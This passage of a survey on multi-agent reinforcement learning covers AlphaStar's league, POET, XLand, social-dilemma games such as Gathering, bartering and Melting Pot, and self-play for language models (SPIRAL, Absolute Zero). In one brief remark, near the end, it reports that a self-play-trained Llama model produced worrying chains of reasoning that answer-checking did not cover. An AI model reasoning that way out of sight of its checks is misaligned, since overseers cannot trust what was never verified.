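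The researchers also used an automatic method to divide play into two-second pieces and sort them into 32 groups. People had to interpret the groups, but the researchers could then count behaviours, whereas accounts of OpenAI Five's style relied mostly on players' impressions. Early in training, agents began waiting in the opponents' base for the opponents' flag to reappear. Following a teammate became very common halfway through training and then almost disappeared, so a description of only the finished agents would have missed it.

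Jaderberg and colleagues acknowledge that keeping the population diverse was difficult. Copying successful agents improves the average quickly, but each copy replaces a network that may have had an unusual and useful way of playing.

### AlphaStar's league

In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build armies and try to destroy each other's buildings. Each chooses one of three races with different units. An army that defeats one kind of unit may be helpless against another, so the game has many rock-paper-scissors cycles. A player has about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step.

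DeepMind's AlphaStar began by imitating people, using 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) explain why self-play needed this help. If an agent that has learned to fight well with ground units tries building aircraft, it will at first use them badly and lose, and it is very unlikely to stumble on the thousands of correct actions that would make aircraft worthwhile. Imitation gave AlphaStar a reasonable start with both kinds of unit.

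The agents then improved by reinforcement learning in a league with 12 learners:

- Three main agents, one for each race, tried to beat everyone.
- Three main exploiters tried only to beat the current main agents.
- Six league exploiters looked for strategies that would beat the whole league.

The system regularly added frozen copies of these learners to the league, which had almost 900 players after 44 days. When a main exploiter beat all the main agents in more than 70% of games, or ran out of time, the system added a copy of it to the league and reset it to the imitation policy. The main agents then had to learn to beat the copy. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) compares exploiters to friends who help a player train by practising one particular strategy rather than trying to become good all-round players.

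Main agents played 35% of their games against current main agents and most of the rest against frozen players. To choose a frozen opponent, the system usually gave it a weight of (1 − x)ᵖ, where x is the learner's chance of beating it and p is a positive constant. Struggling agents used x(1 − x) instead, which favours evenly matched opponents. With p = 1 and only three possible opponents, the choices would be:

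| Learner's chance of winning | Equal choice | Weight 1 − x | Weight x(1 − x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 33% | 7% | 18% |
| 50% | 33% | 36% | 50% |
| 20% | 33% | 57% | 32% |

The emphasis on difficult opponents matters because strong exploiters are rare, and an agent that chose opponents equally would seldom meet one.

### What the league added

Vinyals and colleagues tested the parts of this system in shorter experiments with one race and one map. Each row below adds something to the one before, except that the agent in the second row learned only by imitation:

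| Training | Rating |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without human data | 149 |
| Imitation of human games only | 936 |
| Imitation followed by reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| Penalty for departing from the imitation policy | 1,400 |
| Rewards for following strategies sampled from human games | 1,540 |
| Main exploiters | 1,693 |
| League exploiters | 1,824 |

On the same scale, StarCraft's built-in "very easy" program scored 418, more than the agent without human data, although longer training might have helped that agent. The exploiters clearly improved results, adding 284 points, but human data had added almost 1,400. The league, the best-known part of AlphaStar, refined and combined strategies that people had largely supplied.

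Another test measured strength and forgetting separately. Agents that trained only by self-play were nearly as strong as agents that also faced past players, with ratings of 1,519 and 1,540, but they forgot more. Their win rate against the past version they did worst against was 46%, compared with 71% for the agents that also faced past players.

As training continued, the main exploiters beat the main agents less and less often. Vinyals and colleagues took this as a sign that the main agents were becoming more robust. *TStarBot-X* (2020), which describes a smaller StarCraft league, concludes instead that the exploiters could rarely keep up, and that much of their computing power would have been better used elsewhere. Its own eight exploiters kept training rather than starting again and remained competitive. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also notes that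 the extra agents require a lot of computation.

An exploiter may fail because the main agent has few weaknesses or because the exploiter is not good enough to find them. Each of AlphaStar's main exploiters trained for at most 4 billion steps before a restart, a few per cent of a main agent's training. The main agents also improved against 17 test strategies that were not in the league, which is some independent evidence of robustness.

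### AlphaStar against people

In December 2018 an early version of AlphaStar won all ten of its games against two professionals, Dario Wünsch and Grzegorz Komincz. But it could see more of the map at once and act more often than a person can, and Wünsch was not playing his usual race. A prototype with a more human view of the map then lost to Komincz.

The final version had a limited view and could take at most 22 actions every five seconds. Playing anonymously on the public server, it won 61 of its 90 games and was rated above 99.8% of ranked players. It reached Grandmaster, the top league, with all three races. Up to 180 of the roughly 90,000 ranked players on the European server may still have had higher ratings. OpenAI Five had beaten world champions, but in a version of Dota 2 with only 17 heroes, while AlphaStar played StarCraft without such restrictions.

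Anonymity made the rating fairer, but it also kept opponents from studying AlphaStar. Vinyals and colleagues say their test did not directly measure how easily people could exploit AlphaStar over repeated games. Komincz thought he could still see some of its weaknesses. The games testers in Capture the Flag had needed six hours to turn such observations into reliable wins, and nobody on the public server had that much time with AlphaStar.

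### Generating the environment as well

The agents in Capture the Flag and StarCraft faced varied opponents, but each learned only one game. Other researchers varied the environment itself. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) generated obstacle courses for a two-legged walker in a two-dimensional world.

POET starts with one course and one agent. According to *Co-optimising Robot Morphology and Controller in a Simulated Open-Ended Environment* (2021), the system can make altered copies of a course once that course's agent scores above a minimum. Each agent trains on its own course, and the system periodically tests every agent on every course. If an agent outperforms another course's agent on that course, the system replaces the weaker agent with a copy of the stronger one.

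These transfers matter because practice on one obstacle can be the best preparation for another. POET solved courses that agents could not learn by training on them directly or on steadily harder versions of them, which is good evidence that useful preparation is not always an easier form of the final task. *Enhanced POET* (2020) acknowledges that the original world was limited and that there was no general way to measure open-ended progress. POET's agents also never met, so all the new challenges came from the generator.

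Random generation is simpler, but Jiang (2023), in *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds*, explains that it becomes inadequate as the number of possible environments grows, because a random one is less likely to be useful to a particular agent at a particular moment. Jiang's methods search for environments with high regret, which is the gap between the agent's score and the best possible score. Regret is zero in environments the agent has mastered and also in impossible ones, where no agent could score higher.

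### XLand

DeepMind combined generated environments with a population of agents in XLand. Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, generated both three-dimensional worlds and the games that up to three players play in them. A goal consists of simple conditions, such as being near a purple sphere, holding a cube or seeing an opponent. Conditions can be negated and joined with "and" or "or". At each of 900 steps the reward is

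r = maxᵢ minⱼ φᵢⱼ,

where φᵢⱼ is 1 if condition j of option i is true and 0 otherwise. A player therefore scores whenever every condition of at least one option is true. Hide-and-seek needs only one condition per player: the seeker's goal is to see the opponent, and the hider's is not to be seen. Players know their own goals but not one another's.

Most random combinations were too easy or too hard to teach an agent anything, so the system tried each proposed task ten times with the agent and ten times with a player that acted at random. It kept the task only if the agent rarely scored very well but usually did better than the random player, and the random player did badly. Under one possible setting, the system rejects a task if the random player averages at least 5 points out of 900, if the agent ever scores above 450, or if the agent fails to win by at least 2 points in all ten attempts.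 These thresholds evolved within the population, much as the rewards had in Capture the Flag.

Stooke and colleagues divided an agent's score on each game by the best score that any mixture of known agents could achieve. They then compared agents by their median score and their scores on harder games, because a simple average would have let an agent make up for complete failure at some games by excelling at others. One agent could replace another only if it was at least as good on every measure and better on at least one.

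Training ran for five generations, each of which began by learning from the best agent of the previous one. In the first two generations, an agent that achieved its goal was then rewarded for undoing it, so it had a reason to keep trying things. After these two generations, the best agent scored at least one point in 91% of the test tasks.

The final agent scored at least one point out of 900 in every test task that people could solve, including versions of Capture the Flag and hide-and-seek that it had never played. It experimented with objects until its goal was satisfied, and sometimes used them as simple tools. But one point is a very low bar, and the unfamiliar games used the same kinds of objects and conditions as the training games. More impressively, thirty minutes of practice on a new task could improve the agent's score greatly, while an untrained agent often failed to learn the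 task at all.

After weak transfer results in hide-and-seek, OpenAI hoped that more varied environments would produce more general skills. XLand's results support that idea, although the two projects also used different networks and tests.

### AdA and learning within a task

XLand's successor, AdA (short for adaptive agent), had several attempts at each new task and could use what it remembered from earlier attempts without any change to its weights. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) compares AdA with people on 30 hand-written tasks that AdA had not seen in training. Both improved with more attempts, and on most tasks AdA improved at least as quickly as people did, especially over the first few attempts.

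AdA improved with practice on more than 80% of the tasks. The pretrained hide-and-seek agents in *AgentGarten* could also adapt in this way. The Capture the Flag agents could not adapt like this to the games testers, because they learned only when training changed their weights.

### What people still had to design

Each of these systems automated part of the designer's work and left another part to people:

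| System | What people supplied | What the system chose |
|---|---|---|
| Capture the Flag | One game, a map generator and 13 scoring events | The value of each event, teammates and opponents |
| AlphaStar | One game, recorded human play and a way to compare strategies | Opponents and counter-strategies |
| POET | A walking task and types of obstacle | Which obstacles to combine and how hard to make them |
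| XLand | Objects, conditions for goals and tests for useful tasks | Worlds, games, opponents and the thresholds for the tests |

XLand depended least on individually designed tasks, because its designers wrote components that a program could combine into tasks. Recent work has gone further by also automating the choice of what is worth practising, as in the 2026 system that shows a language model videos of agents and lets it choose their next task. The components still limit what agents can learn. Players in XLand can freeze an object for only five seconds, so however many games the program generated, they could never have learned to lock a ramp away for the rest of a game, as OpenAI's hiders did.

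## Games of mixed motives: reciprocity, trade and social dilemmas

Most of the agents described so far played a special kind of game, in which one side wins and the other loses. Bowen Baker, first author on the hide-and-seek paper, explains in a later paper, *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences* (2020), that two fixed teams in a zero-sum game never have to decide whether to cooperate with each other. They also have a clear target, because the strategy with the best worst-case result is part of a Nash equilibrium. When interests only partly conflict, a game can have several equilibria, and agents that each learn to serve themselves may settle into one that is bad for everybody.

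The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect:

| Your choice | The other player cooperates | The other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | You get 3, the other gets 3 | You get 0, the other gets 4 |
| Defect | You get 4, the other gets 0 | You get 1, the other gets 1 |

Whatever the other player does, you get one point more by defecting. If both players defect for this reason, each gets 1 point instead of the 3 they would have got by both cooperating.

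More generally, let R be the payoff for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, T for defecting against a cooperator and S for cooperating with a defector. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) defines a social dilemma as a game in which R > P, R > S and 2R > T + S, and players have a reason to defect. The reason can be greed (T > R), fear of being exploited (P > S) or both, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

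### Scarce apples and aggression

In most real dilemmas, cooperating takes a long series of actions that an agent has to learn. Leibo and colleagues studied this in a game called Gathering, where two agents collect apples for one point each. Either agent can fire a beam, and an agent that is hit twice leaves the game for a while. Hits earn no points, but removing the other agent leaves the shooter alone with the apples.

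The researchers varied how fast the apples grew back and how long an agent was removed after being hit, and trained agents for 40 million steps. The agents fired the beam more often when apples were scarce or when a hit removed the rival for longer. When apples grew back faster than one agent could pick them, agents had no reason to attack. Agents were rewarded only for apples, so the aggression is emergent in the weak sense, though the designers had supplied the beam and expected this result.

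To check that Gathering was a social dilemma, the researchers matched agents from the peaceful and aggressive settings against one another and put their average scores in payoff tables. Most of the tables that met the conditions for a social dilemma were prisoner's dilemmas.

Leibo and colleagues also found prisoner's dilemmas in a second game, Wolfpack, in which two wolves earn more by catching their prey together. But larger neural networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack, probably because a larger network helps agents learn whichever behaviour is harder. In Gathering, hitting a moving rival is harder than picking apples, and in Wolfpack, hunting together is harder than hunting alone. A payoff table leaves out this difference in difficulty, so it can't predict which behaviour agents will learn first.

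### Overharvesting and recovery

Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, made the regrowth of apples depend on how many remained nearby. An empty spot has a 10% chance per step of growing an apple if more than four apples remain nearby, and a 1% chance if only one or two remain. Once agents have stripped a patch, nothing grows there until the next episode. An agent alone on a small map learned to harvest sustainably.

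Groups did not, at least at first. For about 900 episodes the agents were clumsy and apples stayed plentiful. Then they became so good at harvesting that they exhausted the supply about halfway through each episode. At the low point they were all worse off than when they had moved at random, collecting less than half as many apples.

The recovery began at about episode 1,500, as agents learned to remove rivals for 25 steps with a beam and used it more and more. With fewer agents harvesting at any moment, the apples could regrow, and the total harvest eventually rose slightly above its original level. When the researchers disabled the beam, agents frequently ran out of apples.

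This solution contained another dilemma. Late in training, agents that used the beam always earned more than those that did not, so each agent had a reason to use it, but the average score was highest when seven agents did not use it.

In another experiment, only one of twelve agents could fire. It kept the others out of a small territory and harvested there sustainably, while they depleted the rest of the map. When all the agents could fire, walls with a single entrance made it easier to exclude others, and incomes became less equal.

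An agent's own reward would have revealed little of this, so Perolat and colleagues measured the whole group in four ways. Efficiency is the total reward, sustainability is the average time at which agents collect it, and peace is the average number of agents that are not in time-out. Equality is

E = 1 − Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / (2N Σᵢ Rᵢ),

where Rᵢ is agent i's reward and N is the number of agents. If four agents collect five apples each, E is 1. If one of them collects all 20, E is 1 − 120/160 = 0.25.

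### Crowding as a way to explore

Removing rivals reduced the pressure on the apples. In *Malthusian Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Leibo, Perolat and colleagues instead used population pressure to make agents explore. They divided 960 individuals into "species", whose members shared one network, and spread them over many islands. If a species earned more on one island, more of its members went there in later episodes, and the crowding could make the successful strategy stop working.

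In one game, agents start as young clams that can swim. A clam can settle at any time, and then it feeds at every step but can never move again. Richer feeding places lie more than ten steps away. Agents that learned alone ended up settling immediately, because settling earlier gave them more time to feed. A curiosity reward led agents to the richer places only occasionally. On crowded islands, clams that settled side by side could not feed, so they learned to spread out and found the richer places. They still swam there when the researchers tested them alone.

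Agents trained in groups fixed at 32 also found the richer places, but less consistently, and they later went back to settling immediately. Crowding alone therefore explains much of the result, though the changing population seems to have made it more reliable.

In a second game, agents ate two types of shrub that slowed each other's growth, and earned more by sticking to one type. Each specialist helped agents that ate the other type by eating the shrubs that competed with their food. Four species with separate networks earned more than a single species whose members shared a network. This is better evidence for specialised roles than Neural MMO's maps of territories, because agents could earn high scores only by specialising.

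### Learning whom to trust

People often sustain cooperation through reciprocity, cooperating with those who cooperate in return. A simple example is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Baker used a repeated prisoner's dilemma that lasted ten rounds on average, with payoffs of 2 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, 4 for a lone defector and −2 for a lone cooperator. Against tit-for-tat, constant cooperation earns about 20 points and constant defection earns 4, so a learner has good reason to cooperate. But two selfish agents that train together from scratch usually learn to defect before either discovers tit-for-tat.

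One remedy is to include other agents' rewards in each agent's own, as OpenAI Five did with team spirit. An agent that has met only friendly partners, however, may be easy to exploit. Baker therefore made the agents' concern for one another random and uncertain. In each training episode, agents fell into random groups, and agent i received

r′ᵢ = Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ rⱼ,

where rⱼ is agent j's ordinary reward and Tᵢⱼ is the weight that agent i gives it. The weights for each agent add up to 1. With a weight of 0.6 on its own reward and 0.4 on its partner's, an agent that defects against a cooperator gets 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × (−2) = 1.6. It would get 2 by cooperating, so it no longer gains from defecting.

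Each agent saw only a noisy version of these weights, along with a number for the noise level, and one agent might know much more than the other. An agent that could not tell from this whether its partner was friendly had to judge by the partner's behaviour. For testing, Baker removed the shared rewards and the noise, so that the agents played the original selfish game.

| Training | Against a copy of itself | Against a constant defector |
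|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Defected | Defected |
| Shared rewards, separate noise and noise levels | Cooperated | Mostly defected |
| Shared rewards, separate noise but equal noise levels | Cooperated | Often kept cooperating |
| Shared rewards, identical noise for both agents | Defected | Defected |

These controls are good evidence that the difference in what the agents knew mattered, since noise that was the same for both agents did not help at all. Playing against past versions 10% of the time also made reciprocity much more stable. In two larger games about harvesting apples and cleaning a river, though, random concern for others was enough and uncertainty made no difference.

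In experiments with three agents, some learned from games they had only watched. Baker kept one agent out until the last round, then paired it with a player that had always cooperated or always defected. The agent usually responded in kind, although the two had never played each other. A harder test of reputation gave weaker results. In later trials, which Baker mentions only briefly, reputations emerged much more reliably when some agents could also gain from others' losses.

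Baker also tested whether agents would form teams. In a game for five agents, two that chose each other earned 2 points each, while an agent whose choice was not returned lost 2. Selfish agents formed no pairs, but agents trained with uncertain concern formed pairs that lasted for most of the game. In a physical world with enough food for two of three agents, a single agent suffered up to 90% of the deaths in an episode. The other two had evidently cooperated to keep it from the food.

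Agents trained in fixed teams still controlled the food better, and learning to form teams took millions of episodes. Baker tested only small groups and did not show whether cooperation would survive if the agents kept learning in the purely selfish game.

### A market for apples and bananas

Trade gives selfish agents another reason to cooperate, since both sides can gain from an exchange immediately. In *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Johanson, Hughes and colleagues (2022) built a world of apple farmers and banana farmers. Apple farmers harvested apples easily and bananas slowly, but got 8 points for eating a banana and only 1 for an apple. The reverse was true for banana farmers. Agents could make 18 different offers, such as two apples for one banana, and the program swapped the fruit when two nearby agents' offers were compatible.

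The agents learned to produce what they were good at and trade it for what they liked. Without any programmed prices, they traded about one banana for one apple when both fruits were equally common, and fewer bananas for each apple when apple trees became more common.

On a map divided by walls, apples were cheap in one region and bananas in another. Some agents in the region between them, where trees were scarce, became merchants, buying each fruit where it was cheap and selling it where it was expensive. This is the most impressive result in the study, because a merchant has to give up fruit it could eat, and can profit only after other agents have established different prices in the two regions. Merchants appeared when the middle region had a quarter or a tenth of the usual number of trees, but not when it had half.

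Trade depended on some surprisingly small design choices:

| Change to the design | Result |
|---|---|
| No penalty for hunger | Almost no trade |
| Agents hand over or drop fruit themselves | No trade |
| Offers must match exactly | Little or no trade in 4 of 14 experiments, and erratic prices |
| Agents build offers one fruit at a time | Trade in only 4 of 14 experiments |
| Agents can accept another's offer directly | More trade, but prices favour whichever side makes the offers |
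| Older learning algorithm | No trade, and many agents never learn to feed themselves |

Although trained agents almost never incurred the hunger penalty, it mattered early in training because it encouraged them to carry spare fruit. Without it, agents ate everything at once, which left them nothing to offer, and spent their time slowly producing the fruit they preferred. To separate these two explanations for the lack of trade, Johanson and colleagues removed the penalty and made it impossible for farmers to harvest their preferred fruit. Trade then emerged, but later than with the penalty, so both explanations seem partly right.

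These failures are a problem for the idea of exploration by exploitation. An agent that has learned to eat every apple is doing what currently looks best, which prevents it from discovering something better. The designers also removed the hardest part of trade by making theft impossible, so prices and merchants emerged without agents needing to trust strangers.

Johanson and colleagues also imagined 100 capable agents sharing a realistic world and talking through a large language model. They doubted that this alone would lead to rapid invention, because the world would also have to give the agents a reason to invent.

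### Testing agents with strangers

An agent may cooperate well with its training partners and badly with anyone else. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced more than 80 tests for this problem. Researchers can train their agents in a game as much as they like, but the tests add other trained agents that theirs have never met, and no learning is allowed during a test.

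In some tests, the agents under study are the majority and have to cope with a few strangers. In others they are the minority and may have to follow the strangers' conventions, a problem that also arises with norms among language-model agents. A third kind of test fills the game with copies of one agent to find out what would happen if everyone behaved like it. In Clean Up, for example, berries grow only if somebody cleans a river. An agent that always picks berries can do well while others clean, but in a group of its copies nobody cleans, so no berries grow.

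Leibo and colleagues found that agents trained to maximise the group's total reward often coped worse with unfamiliar partners than agents trained to maximise their own reward. This is likely because agents that train only with cooperative partners never learn how to respond to an uncooperative one, a problem that worried Baker.

The main score is the average reward of the agents under study, so these agents could raise it by exploiting the strangers. Leibo and colleagues suggest measuring the strangers' rewards as well. The tests also disadvantage teams with fixed roles, because each test draws its players independently and may pick two berry pickers and no cleaner.

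*Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) kept the emphasis on testing agents with unfamiliar partners, but a good result on Melting Pot's games does not always mean that agents have passed such tests. *CoDreamer* (2024), for instance, used four of the games without unfamiliar partners and gave every agent the sum of all the agents' rewards. This is a reasonable way to study communication, but the shared reward removes the conflict of interest.

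The older games are still in use. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) uses language models to produce policies for Gathering and the river-cleaning game, and evaluates those policies on efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace, the four measures that Perolat and colleagues introduced.

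## From game agents to language models trained by self-play

OpenAI retired OpenAI Five from competition in April 2019 but said it would keep using Dota 2 to work on learning from less data and on cooperation with people. A year later it released GPT-3, a large language model, or a network trained to predict the next piece of a text. Greg Brockman described GPT-3 as OpenAI's first general-purpose system with an immediate commercial use, in Tech Brew's *On OpenAI’s 5th birthday, we chatted with co-founder Greg Brockman* (2020). By April 2026 Brockman expected text models to lead all the way to artificial general intelligence, according to Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*.

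### What OpenAI took from Dota

The people who worked on OpenAI's Dota project agree that its main lesson was the importance of scale. During the project, Szymon Sidor said in Y Combinator's *Building Dota Bots That Beat Pros* that running existing algorithms on more computers was usually the fastest way to improve, and that good engineers were more valuable than months spent on exotic models. OpenAI drew the same lesson in its April 2019 announcement, and added that achieving this scale took up most of the research effort.

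OpenAI ran PPO at this scale on a system called Rapid, which it also used to train a robotic hand to turn a block. Baker and colleagues trained their hide-and-seek agents on Rapid too. This reuse is good evidence that the Dota project influenced OpenAI's other work on reinforcement learning, but it doesn't show whether the project influenced GPT-3, which learned from stored text and did not need thousands of copies of a game running at once.

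Later accounts are more dramatic. In the interview *Jakub Pachocki and Szymon Sidor* (2025), Pachocki recalls that he and Sidor scaled up a simple method to find out where it would fail, and it never did. Lopatto and Lawler (2026), in a live blog of the trial between Elon Musk and OpenAI, report Brockman's testimony that the first Dota program ran on 16 processor cores, and that every week the number of cores doubled and the AI became twice as good. "Twice as good" has no fixed meaning in Dota, and a year of weekly doubling would have required 7 × 10¹⁶ cores, so Brockman was presumably describing the first few weeks.

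In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) writes that OpenAI became convinced of the value of scale "around 2017", after several projects in self-play, robotics and language had improved with more computing power. Pachocki considers language the most notable of these in retrospect. OpenAI began training the champion version of OpenAI Five only in June 2018, so its success cannot have led to this conclusion. Earlier Dota programs, such as the one-against-one player, may have contributed.

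OpenAI's language project at the time trained a network to predict the text of product reviews. Without labels, the network learned to represent whether a review was positive or negative. Pachocki regards this as the real start of the work that led to GPT. This work ran alongside the Dota project, so the popular story that Dota taught OpenAI to scale and GPT followed is too simple.

Four of the Dota paper's 25 authors (Christopher Berner, Christopher Hesse, Scott Gray and Ilya Sutskever) are also among GPT-3's 31. Bowen Baker, who worked on hide-and-seek, and John Schulman, who worked on PPO, both contributed to *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), which is about checking a language model's reasoning one step at a time. Pachocki and Sidor worked on both the simulated wrestlers and Dota, and later helped develop reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to work through a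 problem in writing before they answer.

OpenAI also reused PPO to train early chat assistants on people's ratings of their answers. These links are well documented. How much the Dota project changed OpenAI's work on language is harder to establish, because we can't observe what the company would have done without it.

### Why text came first

Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher, thinks the whole period of reinforcement learning on games was "a misstep". He told Patel in the interview *Andrej Karpathy* that games seemed an unlikely route to an AI that could do an accountant's job. But his own project at OpenAI, an agent that operated web pages with a keyboard and mouse, also failed, because the agent started with no knowledge, pressed keys more or less at random and almost never received a reward.

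Suppose a task takes ten correct clicks in a row, with 100 things to click each time. An agent that clicks at random succeeds once in 10²⁰ attempts. If it already knows enough to choose correctly half the time, it succeeds about once in 1,000, so reinforcement learning has some successes to learn from.

Pretraining on text supplies this sort of knowledge, which is probably why the pretrained hide-and-seek players in *AgentGarten* built shelters so soon. Learning about walls still took work, but the people who wrote about walls, and whoever trained the model on their writing, had already done most of it. AlphaStar had earlier benefited in a similar way from recorded human games.

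Imitation also has limits. In the 2025 interview, Pachocki says that when asked to solve a mathematics problem, GPT-4 largely imitated how a person might approach it. Reinforcement learning let later models develop their own ways of reasoning. This training usually rewards a model for correct answers, so somebody has to supply problems whose answers a program can check. In 2025, several groups tried to solve this new form of the problem problem with self-play.

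### Both sides of a card game

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) had language models play three simple games against themselves: noughts and crosses, Kuhn poker (a tiny version of poker) and a negotiation game. One network plays both sides, and its prompt specifies which side it is on. At each turn it writes its reasoning and then a move. At the end of the game the winner receives +1 and the loser −1, with no separate reward for good reasoning.

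One side of a game often has an advantage, such as moving first. Liu and colleagues therefore keep a running average of the results for each side of each game, and train on the difference:

b ← αb + (1 − α)R, and A = R − b,

where R is the result, b is the average, α (between 0 and 1) sets how slowly the average changes, and A is the number used to adjust the weights. If the first player averages +0.4, a win counts as 0.6 and a loss as −1.4. Without this correction, the model gradually stopped reasoning. The text it wrote before each move shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none.

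Training consisted of 400 updates with 128 samples of play each, about 51,000 in all. The games contained no mathematics problems, but the models' average scores rose on a set of eight reasoning tests, six of them in mathematics. For comparison, Liu and colleagues trained the same models to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model:

| Model | Before | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
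| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Liu and colleagues also replaced self-play with fixed opponents. The model collapsed when it trained against an opponent that made random moves. Against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, its win rate rose from 0% to 62.5%, but its reasoning scores improved less than with self-play. Liu and colleagues interpret the rising win rate as a sign that the model was exploiting a fixed opponent instead of continuing to learn.

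That interpretation is doubtful, because ordinary learning would also raise the win rate, and a model can still learn from an opponent that wins more than a third of the games. The self-play model won 51% to 52% of its games against a recent version of itself throughout training, but it could have done so by cycling through strategies without improving overall. The reasoning scores are much better evidence for self-play than either win rate.

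### A model that sets its own problems

In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), one model both invents programming problems and solves them. Each problem asks it to predict a program's output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits some examples of inputs and outputs. The computer checks each answer by running the code, so no person has to write the problems or mark the answers.

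The solver is rewarded for correct answers. To reward the proposer, Zhao and colleagues have the solver attempt each problem several times and calculate s, the share of attempts that succeed:

r = 1 − s if s is between 0 and 1, and r = 0 if s is exactly 0 or 1.

They describe this as favouring problems of moderate difficulty, although the formula pays most for a problem that the solver almost always gets wrong. What saves it is the limited number of attempts, because a very hard problem will often have no successes and earn nothing. If the solver has ten attempts and a chance p of succeeding at each, the proposer's expected reward is (1 − p) − (1 − p)¹⁰:

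| Solver's chance of success | Expected reward for the proposer |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.35 |
| 10% | 0.55 |
| 23% | 0.70 |
| 50% | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.10 |

With ten attempts, the proposer earns the most reward for problems the solver gets right a little under a quarter of the time. As the solver improves, old problems earn less reward and the proposer has to find harder ones. XLand's ten trial runs per task had much the same purpose, but its tasks came from a separate generator that wasn't rewarded for making good ones.

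Training began with one example, a program that returns its input unchanged. The proposer was shown some of its earlier problems and told to write something different. A problem counted only if its program ran without errors, used no software packages listed as risky, and gave the same output when run twice.

Zhao and colleagues tested the trained models on three coding tests and six mathematics tests. A 7-billion-weight version of Qwen specialised in code improved from 56.6 to 61.6 on coding and from 23.9 to 39.1 on mathematics, which it had not practised. Its overall average of 50.4 was 1.8 points above the best earlier system of its kind, which had trained on 57,000 curated problems. Larger models gained more, with the overall average rising by 5.7 points for a 3-billion-weight model and by 13.2 for a 14-billion-weight model. Llama gained 3.2 points from self-play, compared with 4.5 from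 training on curated problems.

### What the gains measure

"Zero data" describes only the last stage of training. Qwen had already learned from an enormous amount of human writing and code, so self-play may have mostly taught it to use abilities it already had.

The *SPIRAL* results offer some support for this. Before training, the base model won only 0.2% of games against Gemini at Pig Dice, a dice game not used in its training. After practising only noughts and crosses, it won 97.6%, the same as a model with ordinary instruction training. The base model probably had trouble following the instructions or giving its moves in the right form, which almost any successful training would have fixed. This is more likely than noughts and crosses having taught it so much about dice.

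Training on Kuhn poker alone also raised the smaller Qwen model's average on the reasoning tests to 43.4, within about a point of the result from training on all three games. The game has so few cards that the model is unlikely to have learned enough new mathematics from it to explain the nine-point gain.

The same doubt applies to *Absolute Zero*. The ordinary instruction-trained version of Qwen scored 37.0 in mathematics, so most of the code model's rise from 23.9 to 39.1 brought it to a level that conventional training had already reached. Zhao and colleagues stress that other systems trained on code gained only 0.65 points in mathematics on average. However, four of those six systems started from the instruction-trained model and had less room to improve. The fairer comparison is with the two that started from the same code model as *Absolute Zero*. They gained 3.6 and 4.6 points, still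 far below its gain of 15.2.

Self-play improved performance more than ordinary training on code, and it also slightly improved the DeepSeek model in *SPIRAL*, even though that model had already learned to reason. The small gains for Llama suggest that the method depends heavily on a model's existing abilities. Some of the tests are also short. AIME, an American mathematics competition, has 30 questions a year, so the *Absolute Zero* model's rise from 6.7% to 20.0% on the 2024 questions represents four more correct answers.

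Liu and colleagues looked for more direct evidence of transfer by having GPT-4.1 label the types of reasoning in 290 game records and 46,792 mathematics solutions. Late in training, the model worked through separate cases in 72% of the games and 71% of the solutions. It calculated expected values in 78% of the games but only 28% of the solutions. These frequencies do not show that the habits came from the games, since mathematicians also work through cases. The model can also use a method incorrectly. In one of the published examples, it averages a product over permutations by multiplying the separate averages, which is generally wrong because choosing one number changes which numbers are left.

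These results are harder to call emergent than those in hide-and-seek, where the agents started from random weights. Zhao and colleagues report that their model began writing step-by-step plans as comments in its code. Training did not reward the comments, so they meet the weak definition, but the model had already been trained on a lot of commented code. They also report that the Llama version sometimes produced worrying chains of reasoning, and call for more work on safety. Checking answers with a computer does not prevent this, because the check does not cover the reasoning.

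### Choosing lessons by watching

A language model can also use its pretrained knowledge to coach ordinary game agents as they learn. *Open-ended Multi-agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-modal LLMs* (July 2026) tries this in small StarCraft battles against the game's built-in AI.

The agents train on one battle for 10 million steps, using a multi-agent version of PPO. A small video model then receives the agents' win rate, a recording of them and a list of the battles they have already practised, and recommends the next battle. A separate program matches the recommendation to a real battle, in case the recommended battle does not exist. Each curriculum has 16 battles, and the video model uses only about 1% of the computing time.

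The recording can show progress that the win rate doesn't. In one battle, the agents gained a clear advantage in numbers, then panicked and lost to a single remaining enemy. Their win rate was 0%, the same as if they had never come close to winning. The video model recommended more practice on that battle, and the win rate rose to about 80%.

The researchers tested the curricula by giving the agents another 10 million steps on each of three unfamiliar battles. The table shows the average win rates over five runs. Replay methods choose tasks using a numerical estimate of how much the agent can still learn from them, an approach related to Jiang's search for high regret.

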